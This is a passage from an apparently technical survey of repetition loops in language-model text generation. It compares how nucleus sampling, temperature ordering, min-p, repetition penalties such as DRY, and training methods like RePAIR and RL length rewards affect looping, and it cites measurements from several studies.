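| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Randomness reduced looping compared with greedy decoding, and dropping the tail did not reduce it further. Pure sampling, which keeps the tail, looped in about 11 of the 5,000 texts, and nucleus sampling looped in about 18. Nucleus sampling did produce text about as predictable as human writing, whereas pure sampling's text was much less predictable. Holtzman and colleagues also warned that any sampling method becomes repetitive when its settings are too strict, because it starts to behave like greedy decoding.

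These results come from a 2019 model and very short texts. They measure how often a loop is under way by the 200th token, which depends mostly on how often the model enters one.

### The chance that a loop continues

Chen and Wang studied the way out instead. As long as a model stays in a loop, its context is known in advance: the prompt followed by some number of copies. They could therefore put those copies into the context, read off the model's probabilities, and calculate how likely any sampler would be to continue. For a loop of L tokens:

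Q = c(1) × c(2) × ... × c(L)

P(at least m more copies) = Q(1) × Q(2) × ... × Q(m)

Here c(i) is the probability that the sampler picks the loop's i-th token, Q is the probability of completing one copy, and Q(1), Q(2) and so on are the values of Q for successive copies. When Chen and Wang checked the formula by sampling, loops survived in 78.9% of trials, compared with the calculated 78.6%.

A model repeating a four-token loop might give the tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.97. Under pure sampling, it would complete another copy with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.83. If the token probabilities stay the same, it would complete at least ten more copies with probability 0.83^10, or about 0.16, and would write about five more on average before leaving the loop.

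With top-p 0.9, the model never leaves the loop. The first token has a probability of 0.95, so it is the only token in the nucleus. The sampler drops all other tokens and rescales its probability to 1. The same happens at the other three positions in the loop.

A sampling method locks a position in a repetition loop when it leaves the loop's next token as the only candidate. For any p above one half, nucleus sampling does this exactly when that token's probability reaches p. Below one half, this rule can fail. If p is 0.4 and the loop's token has a probability of 0.45, another token with a probability of 0.55 would be the only candidate, and the loop would end.

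With top-p 0.95, nucleus sampling leaves only the repeating token to choose from at three positions in the loop above. Where that token has a probability of 0.92, at least one other token remains available, and sampling it can take the model out of the loop. In a real loop, however, self-reinforcement tends to raise that probability with each copy, and once it reaches 0.95, the model can only repeat the token.

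### Temperature and the order of the steps

A low temperature makes locks easier to form if the software applies it before top-p, as Hugging Face's library does by default. It increases the probability of the most likely token, which can then reach p from a lower starting point. Chen and Wang show that for temperatures up to 1, a position is certain to lock if the loop token's original probability q satisfies:

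log[q / (1 − q)] ≥ T × log[p / (1 − p)]

T is the temperature. With T = 0.7 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 2.20 = 1.54, which corresponds to q = 0.823. Under top-p 0.9 alone, a token with a probability of 0.85 would leave the position open. A temperature of 0.7 raises that probability to at least 0.92, so the position locks.

The threshold of 0.823 is sufficient but not always necessary. It covers the worst case, in which a single rival has all the remaining probability. If the loop's token has a probability of 0.75 and 25 rivals have 0.01 each, a temperature of 0.7 shrinks the rivals' probabilities enough to raise the loop's token to 0.95.

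Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies top-p before temperature by default. Raising the temperature therefore can't break a locked loop, because a single remaining candidate has a probability of 1 at any temperature. Llama.cpp also applies top-k before top-p, which can make locks more likely. If the loop's token has a probability of 0.93 and the 20 most probable tokens have a combined probability of 0.97, keeping only those 20 raises the loop token's probability to 0.96, which is enough to lock the loop at a top-p of 0.95.

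The next table shows how several settings affect the four-token loop, assuming that the model's probabilities stay the same from copy to copy and that a single rival token has all the remaining probability at each position.

| Setting | One more copy | Ten more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 0.6, no top-p | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
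| Temperature 1.5, then top-p 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

A low temperature makes the loop hard to leave even without top-p. The last two rows use the same two settings in a different order, and the model leaves the loop only in the first of those rows.

### How often loops lock

Chen and Wang tested this on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they used 150 spans of text, including Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, lines of dialogue and code. They repeated each span up to 200 times in the model's context and calculated which positions each sampler would lock. A span counted as locked if the sampler could not leave the loop at any point in the last ten copies.

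Top-p 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of the spans, depending on the model, while pure sampling locked none. The last column of the table below gives the average probability that a model with three copies of a span in its context would follow the loop to the end of the test under top-p 0.9.

| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, temperature 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Chance of staying to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
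| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 89% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 100% | 70% |

For most of these models, the values in the last column are much lower than the rest because locks take time to form. The typical token passed the threshold after a single copy, but a complete lock needs every token to pass it. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies for half of the sentences to lock. Until then, the sampler had many chances to leave the loop. The lock rates show how many loops become permanent if they last long enough, but a model may leave most loops before that happens.

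The low survival rates may understate how often natural loops survive, because most of the spans were ordinary sentences that the researchers had repeated. Mahaut and Franzon found that when a model falls into a loop by itself, the looping text is highly probable from the first cycle, so natural loops probably lock sooner.

### Prompts that already repeat themselves

In an earlier experiment, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) let models write freely after a repetitive prompt and measured how many continuations kept repeating. For *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, they took the first 35 words of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. The prompt about the rapper Jay-Z, for example, ended with "and media proprietor" six times. Four sizes of GPT-2 then wrote five continuations of each prompt.

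| Method | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
| Epsilon sampling | 28% | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Eta sampling | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a small fixed threshold, such as 0.0003. Eta sampling lowers the threshold when the model is very uncertain. Both can keep tokens that top-p sampling would drop. For example, after the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only "Trump", although another surname could have a probability of up to 0.04, which is high for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

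This supports the idea that top-p helps keep loops going, but Hewitt and colleagues measured repetition indirectly. They counted a continuation as repetitive if the model gave its tokens a typical probability above about 0.37, so some predictable text without a loop could have been counted too.

The prompts resemble a looping transcript passed from a speech model to a second model. Judging by these results, keeping more alternatives to the repeated token would roughly halve the risk that the second model continues the loop. But with the two methods that do this, between 11% and 40% of the continuations still repeated.

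### Loops that last without a lock

A loop can run to the length limit even when the sampler could pick a different token at every step. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured texts each, such as JSON records, tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The default settings were a temperature of 0.6 for both models, with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for Qwen3-4B and top-p 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the average share of the requested items that each model produced.

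| Setting | Loops to the limit, Qwen | Loops to the limit, Llama | Items produced, Qwen | Items produced, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59 | 54 | 34.0% | 66.1% |
| Temperature 0.6, all tokens kept | 53 | 40 | 30.4% | 65.3% |
| Temperature 1, all tokens kept | 24 | 0 | 40.1% | 46.7% |

Keeping all the tokens made locks impossible but prevented only a few loops, and differences of 6 and 14 could easily be due to chance. Raising the temperature to 1 had a much larger effect. For Llama, it removed every loop that ran to the limit, but the model also produced far fewer of the requested items.

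Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, offers an explanation based on GPT-2 and the Pythia models. The chance of leaving a loop depends on the gap between the logit of the loop's next token and that of its best rival. It follows the same law as the chance that a particle in a dip gains enough energy to get over the edge:

P(rival) / P(loop token) = exp(−gap / T)

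With a logit gap of 6, the rival token is 0.25% as probable as the loop's next token at a temperature of 1, but only 0.0045% as probable at 0.6. This makes the model about 55 times less likely to leave the loop at each token. At 0.6, the loop will usually reach a limit of 3,000 tokens whether or not top-p excludes the rival token.

Longer outputs give the model more chances to leave a loop. It should escape about once in N tokens if N × exp(−gap / T) = 1, so it needs a temperature of roughly gap / log N. For a gap of 6, that is 0.87 over 1,000 tokens and 0.65 over 10,000. But the gap widens as the loop repeats and then levels off, and Farid found that larger models need a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop.

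In Chen and Wang's measurements of pure sampling, the typical chance of leaving a loop during one copy, after 200 copies, was about one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B but one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a 20-token loop would run for another 126,000 tokens on average. Pure sampling always leaves some chance of escape, but at that rate the model would reach any practical output limit first.

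### Long outputs and high temperatures

At a temperature of 1, dropping unlikely tokens seems to matter more. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) disabled the end-of-sequence (EOS) token and had ten models write 16,000 tokens per output. With top-p or several similar methods, 95% to 100% of outputs ended in a loop, about as many as with greedy decoding. The rate was 56% with top-k at k = 50, which always keeps alternatives to the most likely token, and 41% with pure sampling.

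Temperature may explain why Chen and Wang found only a small difference. At 0.6, the competing tokens are so improbable that restoring them has little effect, while at 1 they still have a reasonable chance of being chosen. This comparison is tentative because the two studies also used different models, lengths and definitions of a loop. Forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped also encourages loops. When Roush and colleagues let nine of the models stop and then asked them to continue, the loop rate for top-p fell to 50%.

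They also tested whether always keeping the two most probable tokens would be enough to reduce looping. At a temperature of 1, this made almost no difference with the strict sampling methods. It prevented locks, but a second token with a probability of one in a million is almost never picked. Top-k and pure sampling probably looped less because they keep many tokens that each have a small chance of ending a loop, and these chances add up. The wider choice of tokens probably also helps a model avoid entering a loop.

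A much higher temperature makes tokens that would end the loop likely enough to be sampled, but it also lets very unlikely tokens into the nucleus. The software in these tests applied temperature before top-p, as vLLM does by default. When the temperature was raised from 1 to 2, the typical top-p nucleus grew from 2 tokens to about 90,000, and the text became gibberish from the first paragraph. Coding agents that used top-p solved 36 of 100 software problems at a temperature of 1 and none at 2, because their commands no longer made sense.

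Farid found a similar trade-off in GPT-2 and Pythia, which produced coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts not at all. Raising the temperature as soon as a loop started removed exact loops from GPT-2's output, as did deleting the text back to the start of the loop. But neither method produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

### Min-p

Min-p is a newer alternative to top-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines it as keeping each token whose probability is at least a set fraction β of the highest probability at that step, and recommends a β of 0.05 to 0.1. The cut-off is stricter when the model is more confident.

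Min-p locks a position when the loop's token is more than 1/β times as probable as its strongest rival, which is more than ten times for β = 0.1. Suppose the loop's token has a probability of 0.6 and 20 rivals have 0.02 each. Top-p 0.9 keeps many of the rivals, but min-p drops them all because none reaches 0.06. The reverse, where top-p 0.9 locks and min-p doesn't, can happen only in a narrow range of probabilities. An example is when the loop's token has a probability of 0.905 and a single rival has 0.095.

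Chen and Wang found that min-p 0.1 locked 85% to 100% of the test spans, slightly more than top-p 0.9 in the models where the two differed. Min-p therefore doesn't protect against a loop once it is established. Raising the temperature weakens the locks if the software applies temperature before min-p. At a temperature of 2, min-p 0.1 locks the loop's token only if it was originally more than 100 times as probable as its nearest rival.

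The case for min-p is that it improves text quality at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues report that Mistral 7B scored 18.42% with min-p and 0.68% with top-p on school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.5. But Schaeffer (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human evaluations by Nguyen and colleagues and found that min-p did not improve quality, diversity or the balance between them. Roush and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original min-p paper, found that min-p had a large advantage over top-p for coding agents at a temperature of 1.5 but made no meaningful difference at 1.

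### Sampling in transcription

A less probable word is usually wrong in a transcript, although it may be just as good as the most probable one in a story. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Transcription Prompt-based Efficient Audio Large Language Model for Robust Speech Recognition*, reject sampling for this reason. They also reject a simple token limit as a cure for repetition. They connected a speech encoder to Qwen-7B, a language model, and tested the system on Mandarin recordings from the internet and meetings.

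| Method | Looping sentences per 10,000, internet | Character error rate, internet | Looping sentences per 10,000, meetings | Character error rate, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.6 | 9.18% | 9.6 | 15.30% |
| Sampling from the top 3 tokens | 0.3 | 11.14% | 6.0 | 17.64% |
| Greedy, with a draft transcript | 2.8 | 8.47% | 0 | 13.94% |
| The same, with a length check | 0 | 8.09% | 0 | 13.83% |

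Nucleus sampling removed most of the loops in the internet recordings and over a third of those in the meeting recordings, but it added about two wrong characters per hundred. Loops affected fewer than one sentence in 1,000, so the added errors outweighed the benefit.

The better solution uses a second recogniser, which can't loop in the same way because it works through the audio frame by frame. The language model receives this recogniser's draft along with the audio. If the model's transcript grows to more than 1.5 times the length of the draft, the software discards the transcript and has the model correct the draft in a single pass. The system already had a fixed limit of 200 tokens, but this second limit triggers a replacement, so the user gets a complete transcript.

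Li and colleagues tested top-k, and nucleus sampling would probably have introduced fewer errors. If the correct word has a probability of 0.98, top-p 0.9 always picks it, while top-k with k = 3 picks a wrong word up to 2% of the time. When two words have similar probabilities, both methods will often pick the wrong one. But nucleus sampling would also be less useful against an established loop. The repeated word can have the same 0.98 probability, and because the sampler uses only the probabilities, it would always pick that word too.

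Coding agents have the same problem, because a command has to be exact. When Roush and colleagues guaranteed a second candidate at every step, one sampling method almost stopped looping in fiction at a temperature of 2. But the same change raised coding agents' malformed commands from 0.06 to 9.6 per task.

For transcription, greedy decoding with a check afterwards, as in Whisper's software, is therefore a sensible default.

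### Entering and leaving a loop

Nucleus sampling helps prevent a loop while the model has several plausible next tokens, because a random choice can lead away from a phrase that greedy decoding would repeat. Such choices are common in prose. With the default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of the prose from Qwen3-4B but in 21% of its structured texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. In structured text, the model probably gives brackets, field names and line breaks a probability near 1 even the first time they appear, so the nucleus often contains a single token before any loop begins.

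Nucleus sampling makes a loop impossible to leave once every token in it has a probability of at least p, because all other tokens are then excluded. A higher p delays this but may not prevent it. After 200 copies, the typical loop token had a probability of at least 0.997 in all eleven models, so even a top-p of 0.99 would leave only the loop token at many positions. Switching top-p off, or applying a higher temperature before it, makes other tokens available again but also makes incoherent text more likely. Neither change helps much when the loop token is thousands of times more probable than the alternatives. A repetition penalty reduces that lead directly by lowering the repeated token's score.

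## Repetition penalties and training against loops

Llama.cpp applies repetition penalties before nucleus sampling, so a large enough penalty can bring other tokens back into the nucleus and break a loop. Penalties differ in how large they can become and in how much correct repetition they suppress. Training can instead lower the probability the model assigns to the loop, but this requires access to the weights.

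### What each penalty does to a score

The setting that most software calls the repetition penalty is multiplicative. It changes the logit z of every token that has already appeared, using a constant θ that is typically between 1.1 and 1.3:

z' = z / θ, if z is zero or positive

z' = z × θ, if z is negative

Negative logits need their own rule because dividing them would move them closer to zero and make the token more likely.

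A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance, so it is ten times as large for a token that has appeared ten times as for one that has appeared once. N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a run of n tokens already in the text. With n = 4, the model can't write the same sequence of four tokens twice, even in a name or a quotation.

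DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a repeated passage. For each candidate, it finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurred earlier with that candidate straight after it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, give the rule for a run of n tokens, where n is at least a:

z' = z − λ × b^(n − a)

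The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. In "leaves at noon at noon at", the last three words also appear earlier, followed by "noon". If each word is one token, DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4, from the logit of "noon".

The next table shows how much each penalty lowers the logit of the first token in a five-token loop, if that token occurs once per copy and its logit starts at 20.

| Copies already written | Presence, 1.0 | Frequency, 0.1 | Multiplicative, 1.3 | DRY |
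|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 70 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | over 20 billion |

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, base their LZ penalty on data compression. For each candidate, they calculate how many bits a compressor would need to add it to the recent text, leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate:

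bits = log2(vocabulary size), if the token isn't in the last 512 tokens

bits = log2(δ), if it last occurred δ tokens ago but doesn't continue a repeat

bits = log2[1 + (d − m − 1) / (m × d)] − 1, if it continues a repeat of m tokens from d tokens back

The penalty adds 0.15 times this number to the token's logit. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a new token gets 17 bits, a token from 100 positions back gets 6.6, and a token that continues a long repeat gets about −1. The penalty therefore depends on how long and how recent the repeat is.

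### Bounded and growing penalties

Chen and Wang divide penalties into those with a maximum size and those that keep growing as a loop continues. Suppose the loop's next token has an original probability q and a penalty d. With top-p set to p, its position is certain to lock, leaving that token as the only candidate, if:

log[q / (1 − q)] − d ≥ log[p / (1 − p)]

With top-p 0.9, a penalty of 1 raises the locking threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, a penalty of 2 to 0.985, and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. A bounded penalty therefore delays a lock but can't rule it out. In all eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, the typical loop token eventually became probable enough to pass all three raised thresholds.

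A growing penalty eventually forces the model out of the loop, provided that some tokens escape the penalty. With top-p above one half, the loop is certain to end if the penalty d grows without limit and the tokens that haven't yet appeared in the text have a total probability, before the penalty, that stays above some fixed positive value. Without the second condition, these tokens could become improbable as fast as the penalty grows.

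The penalty must also cover enough of the preceding text. Llama.cpp's frequency penalty counts only the last 64 tokens by default. A token that occurs once in a 20-token loop can appear at most four times in that window, so at 0.5 per appearance its total penalty never exceeds 2.

Chen and Wang calculated which loops would stay locked under each penalty, using the same 150 repeated spans as in their top-p tests. The ranges cover all eleven models.

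| Penalty, applied before top-p 0.9 | Kind | Spans still locked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | Bounded | 19–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | Bounded | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | Bounded | 7–99% |
| Multiplicative, stronger, last 64 tokens | Bounded | 0–35% |
| Frequency, whole text | Growing | 0% |
| DRY | Growing in most loops | 0–2% |

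Even when a frequency penalty is guaranteed to end a loop, it may take a long time. At the most resistant position Chen and Wang measured, a penalty of 0.1 could need 376 copies of the loop to end the repetition, or 7,520 tokens for a 20-token loop.

The model can also leave one loop and enter another. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over the whole output, Llama-3.1-8B looped in 85 of 360 structured texts, up from 58 without the penalty, although only seven of the 85 loops ran to the limit. It also produced only 43% of the requested items, down from 66%. Ginart and colleagues saw a similar pattern in long reasoning by QwQ-32B, which repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another. In an output of several thousand tokens, the frequency penalty effectively bans common words and punctuation.

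The LZ penalty's gap between a new token and one that continues a repeat can't exceed 18 bits, or 2.7 after multiplying by 0.15. By Chen and Wang's rule, a gap of that size raises the threshold for top-p 0.9 to about 0.993, so many established loops would probably continue. But Ginart and colleagues report that with the penalty, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model almost never looped on science and mathematics questions, even with greedy decoding, and lost no accuracy. The best multiplicative penalty left loops in up to about 4% of low-temperature responses. The LZ penalty probably works by discouraging the first few repeats, before the loop's tokens become nearly certain.

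### Damage to structured text

Structured formats require repetition. A JSON file needs the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout, and a multiplicative penalty lowers their logits as it would in a loop. If the correct token has a positive logit z and the runner-up hasn't appeared yet, greedy decoding switches to the runner-up when the gap between their logits is less than:

z × (1 − 1/θ)

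If the correct token has a logit of 20, the penalty moves it below the runner-up when the gap between their logits is less than 1.8 at θ = 1.1, or less than 4.6 at θ = 1.3. At θ = 1.3, a correct bracket can therefore rank below the runner-up even if it was almost 100 times as probable before the penalty.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested repetition penalties on 200 real-world JSON schemas, which specify the fields a file must contain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced valid output for 97% of the schemas without a penalty, 95.5% with θ = 1.1 and 23% with θ = 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 came from schemas with no required fields. With llama.cpp's default 64-token window, the share of valid outputs was 12%, which Hollows attributes to the penalty falling mostly on the brackets and commas the model needed next.

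The same θ also has different effects on different models. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the effect of the multiplicative penalty. Suppose a repeated token has a logit of 10 and a new one has 8. With θ = 1.3, the repeated token's logit falls to 7.7, below the new token's. If every logit were 8 lower, the original probabilities would be the same, but the repeated token's logit would fall only from 2 to 1.5 and stay above the new token's logit of 0.

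To test this, Hollows ran five models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. With θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs. Most of those differences followed from a single early change, since two texts rarely agree again once they diverge. With a presence penalty, the two runs produced identical text.

Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits removes its dependence on where the logits' zero point lies. It also brought the rate of valid JSON back up to 97% at θ = 1.3, but mainly because the penalty became weaker. On six of seven models, no setting of the corrected version Hollows tried suppressed repetition as strongly as the ordinary version does at θ = 1.3.

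Chen and Wang's results suggest that frequency penalties can also cause this damage, although Hollows says that presence and frequency penalties avoid it because they subtract instead of multiplying. On Qwen3-4B, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over a 4,096-token window lowered the share of valid JSON from 26.7% to 15.6%, while a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the same window raised it to 51.1%. The multiplicative penalty probably helped by preventing loops that would have ruined the file. Each figure comes from only 45 outputs, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

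Weidmann and colleagues compared several penalties on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first column of figures gives the share of steps at which the new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. The other two columns give the accuracy of the much larger Llama-3-70B on general knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Method | Steps extending a repeat | MMLU | GSM8K |
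|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Presence | 11.2% | – | – |
| Frequency | 9.7% | – | – |
| Multiplicative | 8.3% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram blocking, n = 4 | 4.3% | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 79.1% | 92.0% |

DRY halved repetition without a measurable loss on either test. A control that penalised random tokens equally often left repetition at 12.1%, so the benefit comes from matching repeated passages. But the outputs had at most 256 tokens, too few to show how DRY affects loops that run for thousands of tokens.

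### DRY's blind spot

DRY protects formatting with sequence breakers, which by default are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. DRY never penalises a breaker, and a match can't extend back past one. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token required by the format rose from 1.2% to 28.4%.

The breakers also stop DRY's penalty from growing in some loops. If the longest stretch between breakers is g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1 tokens, however many copies the model has written. The penalty is then at most:

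λ × b^(g − 1 − a)

With the usual settings, DRY's maximum penalty is 0.8 for g = 3, 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. DRY is therefore weak on the kind of text that loops most, such as JSON records, short list items and lines of dialogue, because its sequence breakers are close together.

Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the loops that top-p had locked stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% with a colon after every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which aren't breakers, DRY unlocked every loop. In ordinary generation with six models, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY on had at most seven tokens between breakers.

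Their remedy is a count term, which ignores breakers. It counts how often the last 24 tokens have already occurred with the same candidate straight after them. If that number is c, and c is at least 2, the term subtracts:

0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

The penalty is 0.8 at c = 2, 7.2 at c = 4 and 65 at c = 6, so it soon outweighs the model's bias toward the loop. It is based on only the previous 4,096 tokens, but Chen and Wang calculate that this is enough for loops of up to 678 tokens.

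The test of 1,800 structured texts used DRY as the safeguard against repetition. The table compares DRY with the other settings and also gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Setting | Texts with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' defaults | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% |
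| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% |

Adding the count term to DRY eliminated the loops that ran to the limit. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining loops typically ended after five or six copies. Removing DRY's breakers also prevented loops on these two models, but it roughly halved the share of valid JSON.

### When repetition is correct

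DRY reduced accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points across MATH-500 and GSM8K. Mathematical working constantly reuses expressions, and DRY starts to penalise a repeat at its third token. On one problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

The DRY penalty also caused some of the non-termination it is meant to prevent. With DRY, Qwen3-4B failed 85 MATH-500 problems that it had solved without the penalty, and 58 of those responses ran to the token limit.

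By contrast, Weidmann and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored almost the same on GSM8K with and without DRY. They had DRY look back only 1,024 tokens, a quarter of Chen and Wang's setting. But when Chen and Wang also tried 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B was still 9.2 points below its normal MATH-500 score, so most of the difference probably comes from Chen and Wang's smaller models and harder problems.

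DRY did the most harm when the prompt called for exact repetition. Chen and Wang asked the models to do things like copy a sentence eight times or repeat a chorus after each verse. DRY reduced the share of these tasks completed from 95% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% for Qwen3-4B, and adding the count term didn't change the results. When the models had to copy a fixed note into every record, they inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the penalty but made the copies wrong.

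The count term alone is less harmful. In a stricter test with 160 attempts per model, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times with default settings, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count term alone. But four of the five models produced fewer new list items with the count term than with DRY. Chen and Wang therefore recommend the combination for long lists and the count term alone for reasoning and copying.

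Switching off a repetition penalty doesn't always restore correct repetition. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) had six speech synthesis models read sentences in which a word occurred at least six times in a row. Only 18.2% of the recordings repeated the word the right number of times, while 94.3% were correct for sentences of the same length without consecutive repeats. Three of the models use no repetition penalty and had the same problem. A fourth, tested with its penalty disabled, got 10% of the repetitive sentences right and all of the comparison sentences, so the penalty can't be the main cause of the errors in these four models.

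### Training a model out of loops

Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019. It raises the probability of the correct next token, as ordinary training does, but also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Like a presence penalty, it discourages reuse without teaching the model what to write instead, and it often makes the model's predictions worse.

In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on pruned models, which have had some parameters removed to save memory and time. Pruning makes loops more common even when standard test scores hold up. With greedy decoding, repetition took up most of the text in 26.6% of outputs from an unpruned Llama model and 63.1% after pruning and fine-tuning.

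Small changes at the start of a loop can prevent it. Lee and colleagues took looping outputs from the unpruned model, replaced the first two tokens of the loop with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling.

They separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it. If R is the chance of entering, ρ the highest chance of staying at any step, and k the number of steps before repetition dominates the text, then:

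P(repetition dominates) ≤ R × ρ^k

Small reductions in ρ have a large effect because they apply at every step. With k = 50, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces the bound from 0.61 × R to 0.22 × R.

FOCUS mainly tries to prevent a pruned model from entering loops. It uses distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the original model's probabilities, but gives extra weight to tokens that have very high or very low probability under the original model. This is meant to stop the pruned model from giving too much probability to implausible tokens that could start a loop.

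RePAIR targets the point where a loop begins. Lee and colleagues collected repetitive outputs from the pruned model, cut each one just before the first repeat, and had the original model write a new continuation. They then trained the pruned model with this loss:

loss = max(0, m + ℓ(good) − ℓ(loop))

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, so more probable text has a lower ℓ. The loss reaches zero once ℓ for the good continuation is at least m lower than ℓ for the loop. Training on document transcripts with direct preference optimisation (DPO) also used looping outputs as bad examples, but DPO compares whole outputs, while RePAIR compares only what follows the start of the loop. In a direct comparison, RePAIR reduced the share of four-token runs that were repeats from 9.7% to 5.5%, and DPO reduced it to 6.5%.

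The next table gives the results for models with a quarter of their width removed. An output counts as repetitive if one repeated phrase makes up at least 30% of it. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Training after pruning | Repetitive, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Repetitive, Llama-2-13B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 | 1.13% | 13.90 |
| With unlikelihood training | 5.37% | 21.67 | 1.50% | 13.90 |
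| With DITTO (artificial loops) | 5.27% | 22.07 | 1.30% | 14.19 |
| With RePAIR | 2.23% | 22.05 | 0.50% | 13.95 |
| FOCUS | 1.73% | 22.32 | 0.13% | 15.41 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.57% | 23.12 | 0.00% | 15.50 |

FOCUS and RePAIR together nearly eliminated repetition, with a modest increase in perplexity. But better repetition scores didn't always mean better text. When Lee and colleagues had another language model judge the outputs, it chose FOCUS and ordinary distillation 40.1% of the time each. The outputs were only 100 tokens long, so the results don't show whether the models would avoid loops in long answers.

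### What reinforcement learning teaches about stopping

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training makes the answers with above-average scores more probable. Developers set a length limit to save computation, so they must decide how to score an answer that reaches it.

The simplest way to train a model against loops is to penalize responses that are too long. *MR. Judge* (2025) describes a model that began to repeat itself or reason without end after fine-tuning on long examples. Its developers gave no reward to responses over 1,024 tokens. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a stricter scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that is too long.

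A response cut off by a length limit may have been sound reasoning that needed more tokens. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of responses at the start of training. Penalizing all of them would discourage good long reasoning along with loops.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tries two alternatives. Masking leaves cut-off answers out of the loss, so the model learns nothing from them. When the developers added masking to their basic method, Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME problems rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a gradual penalty for answers between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens:

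length reward = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

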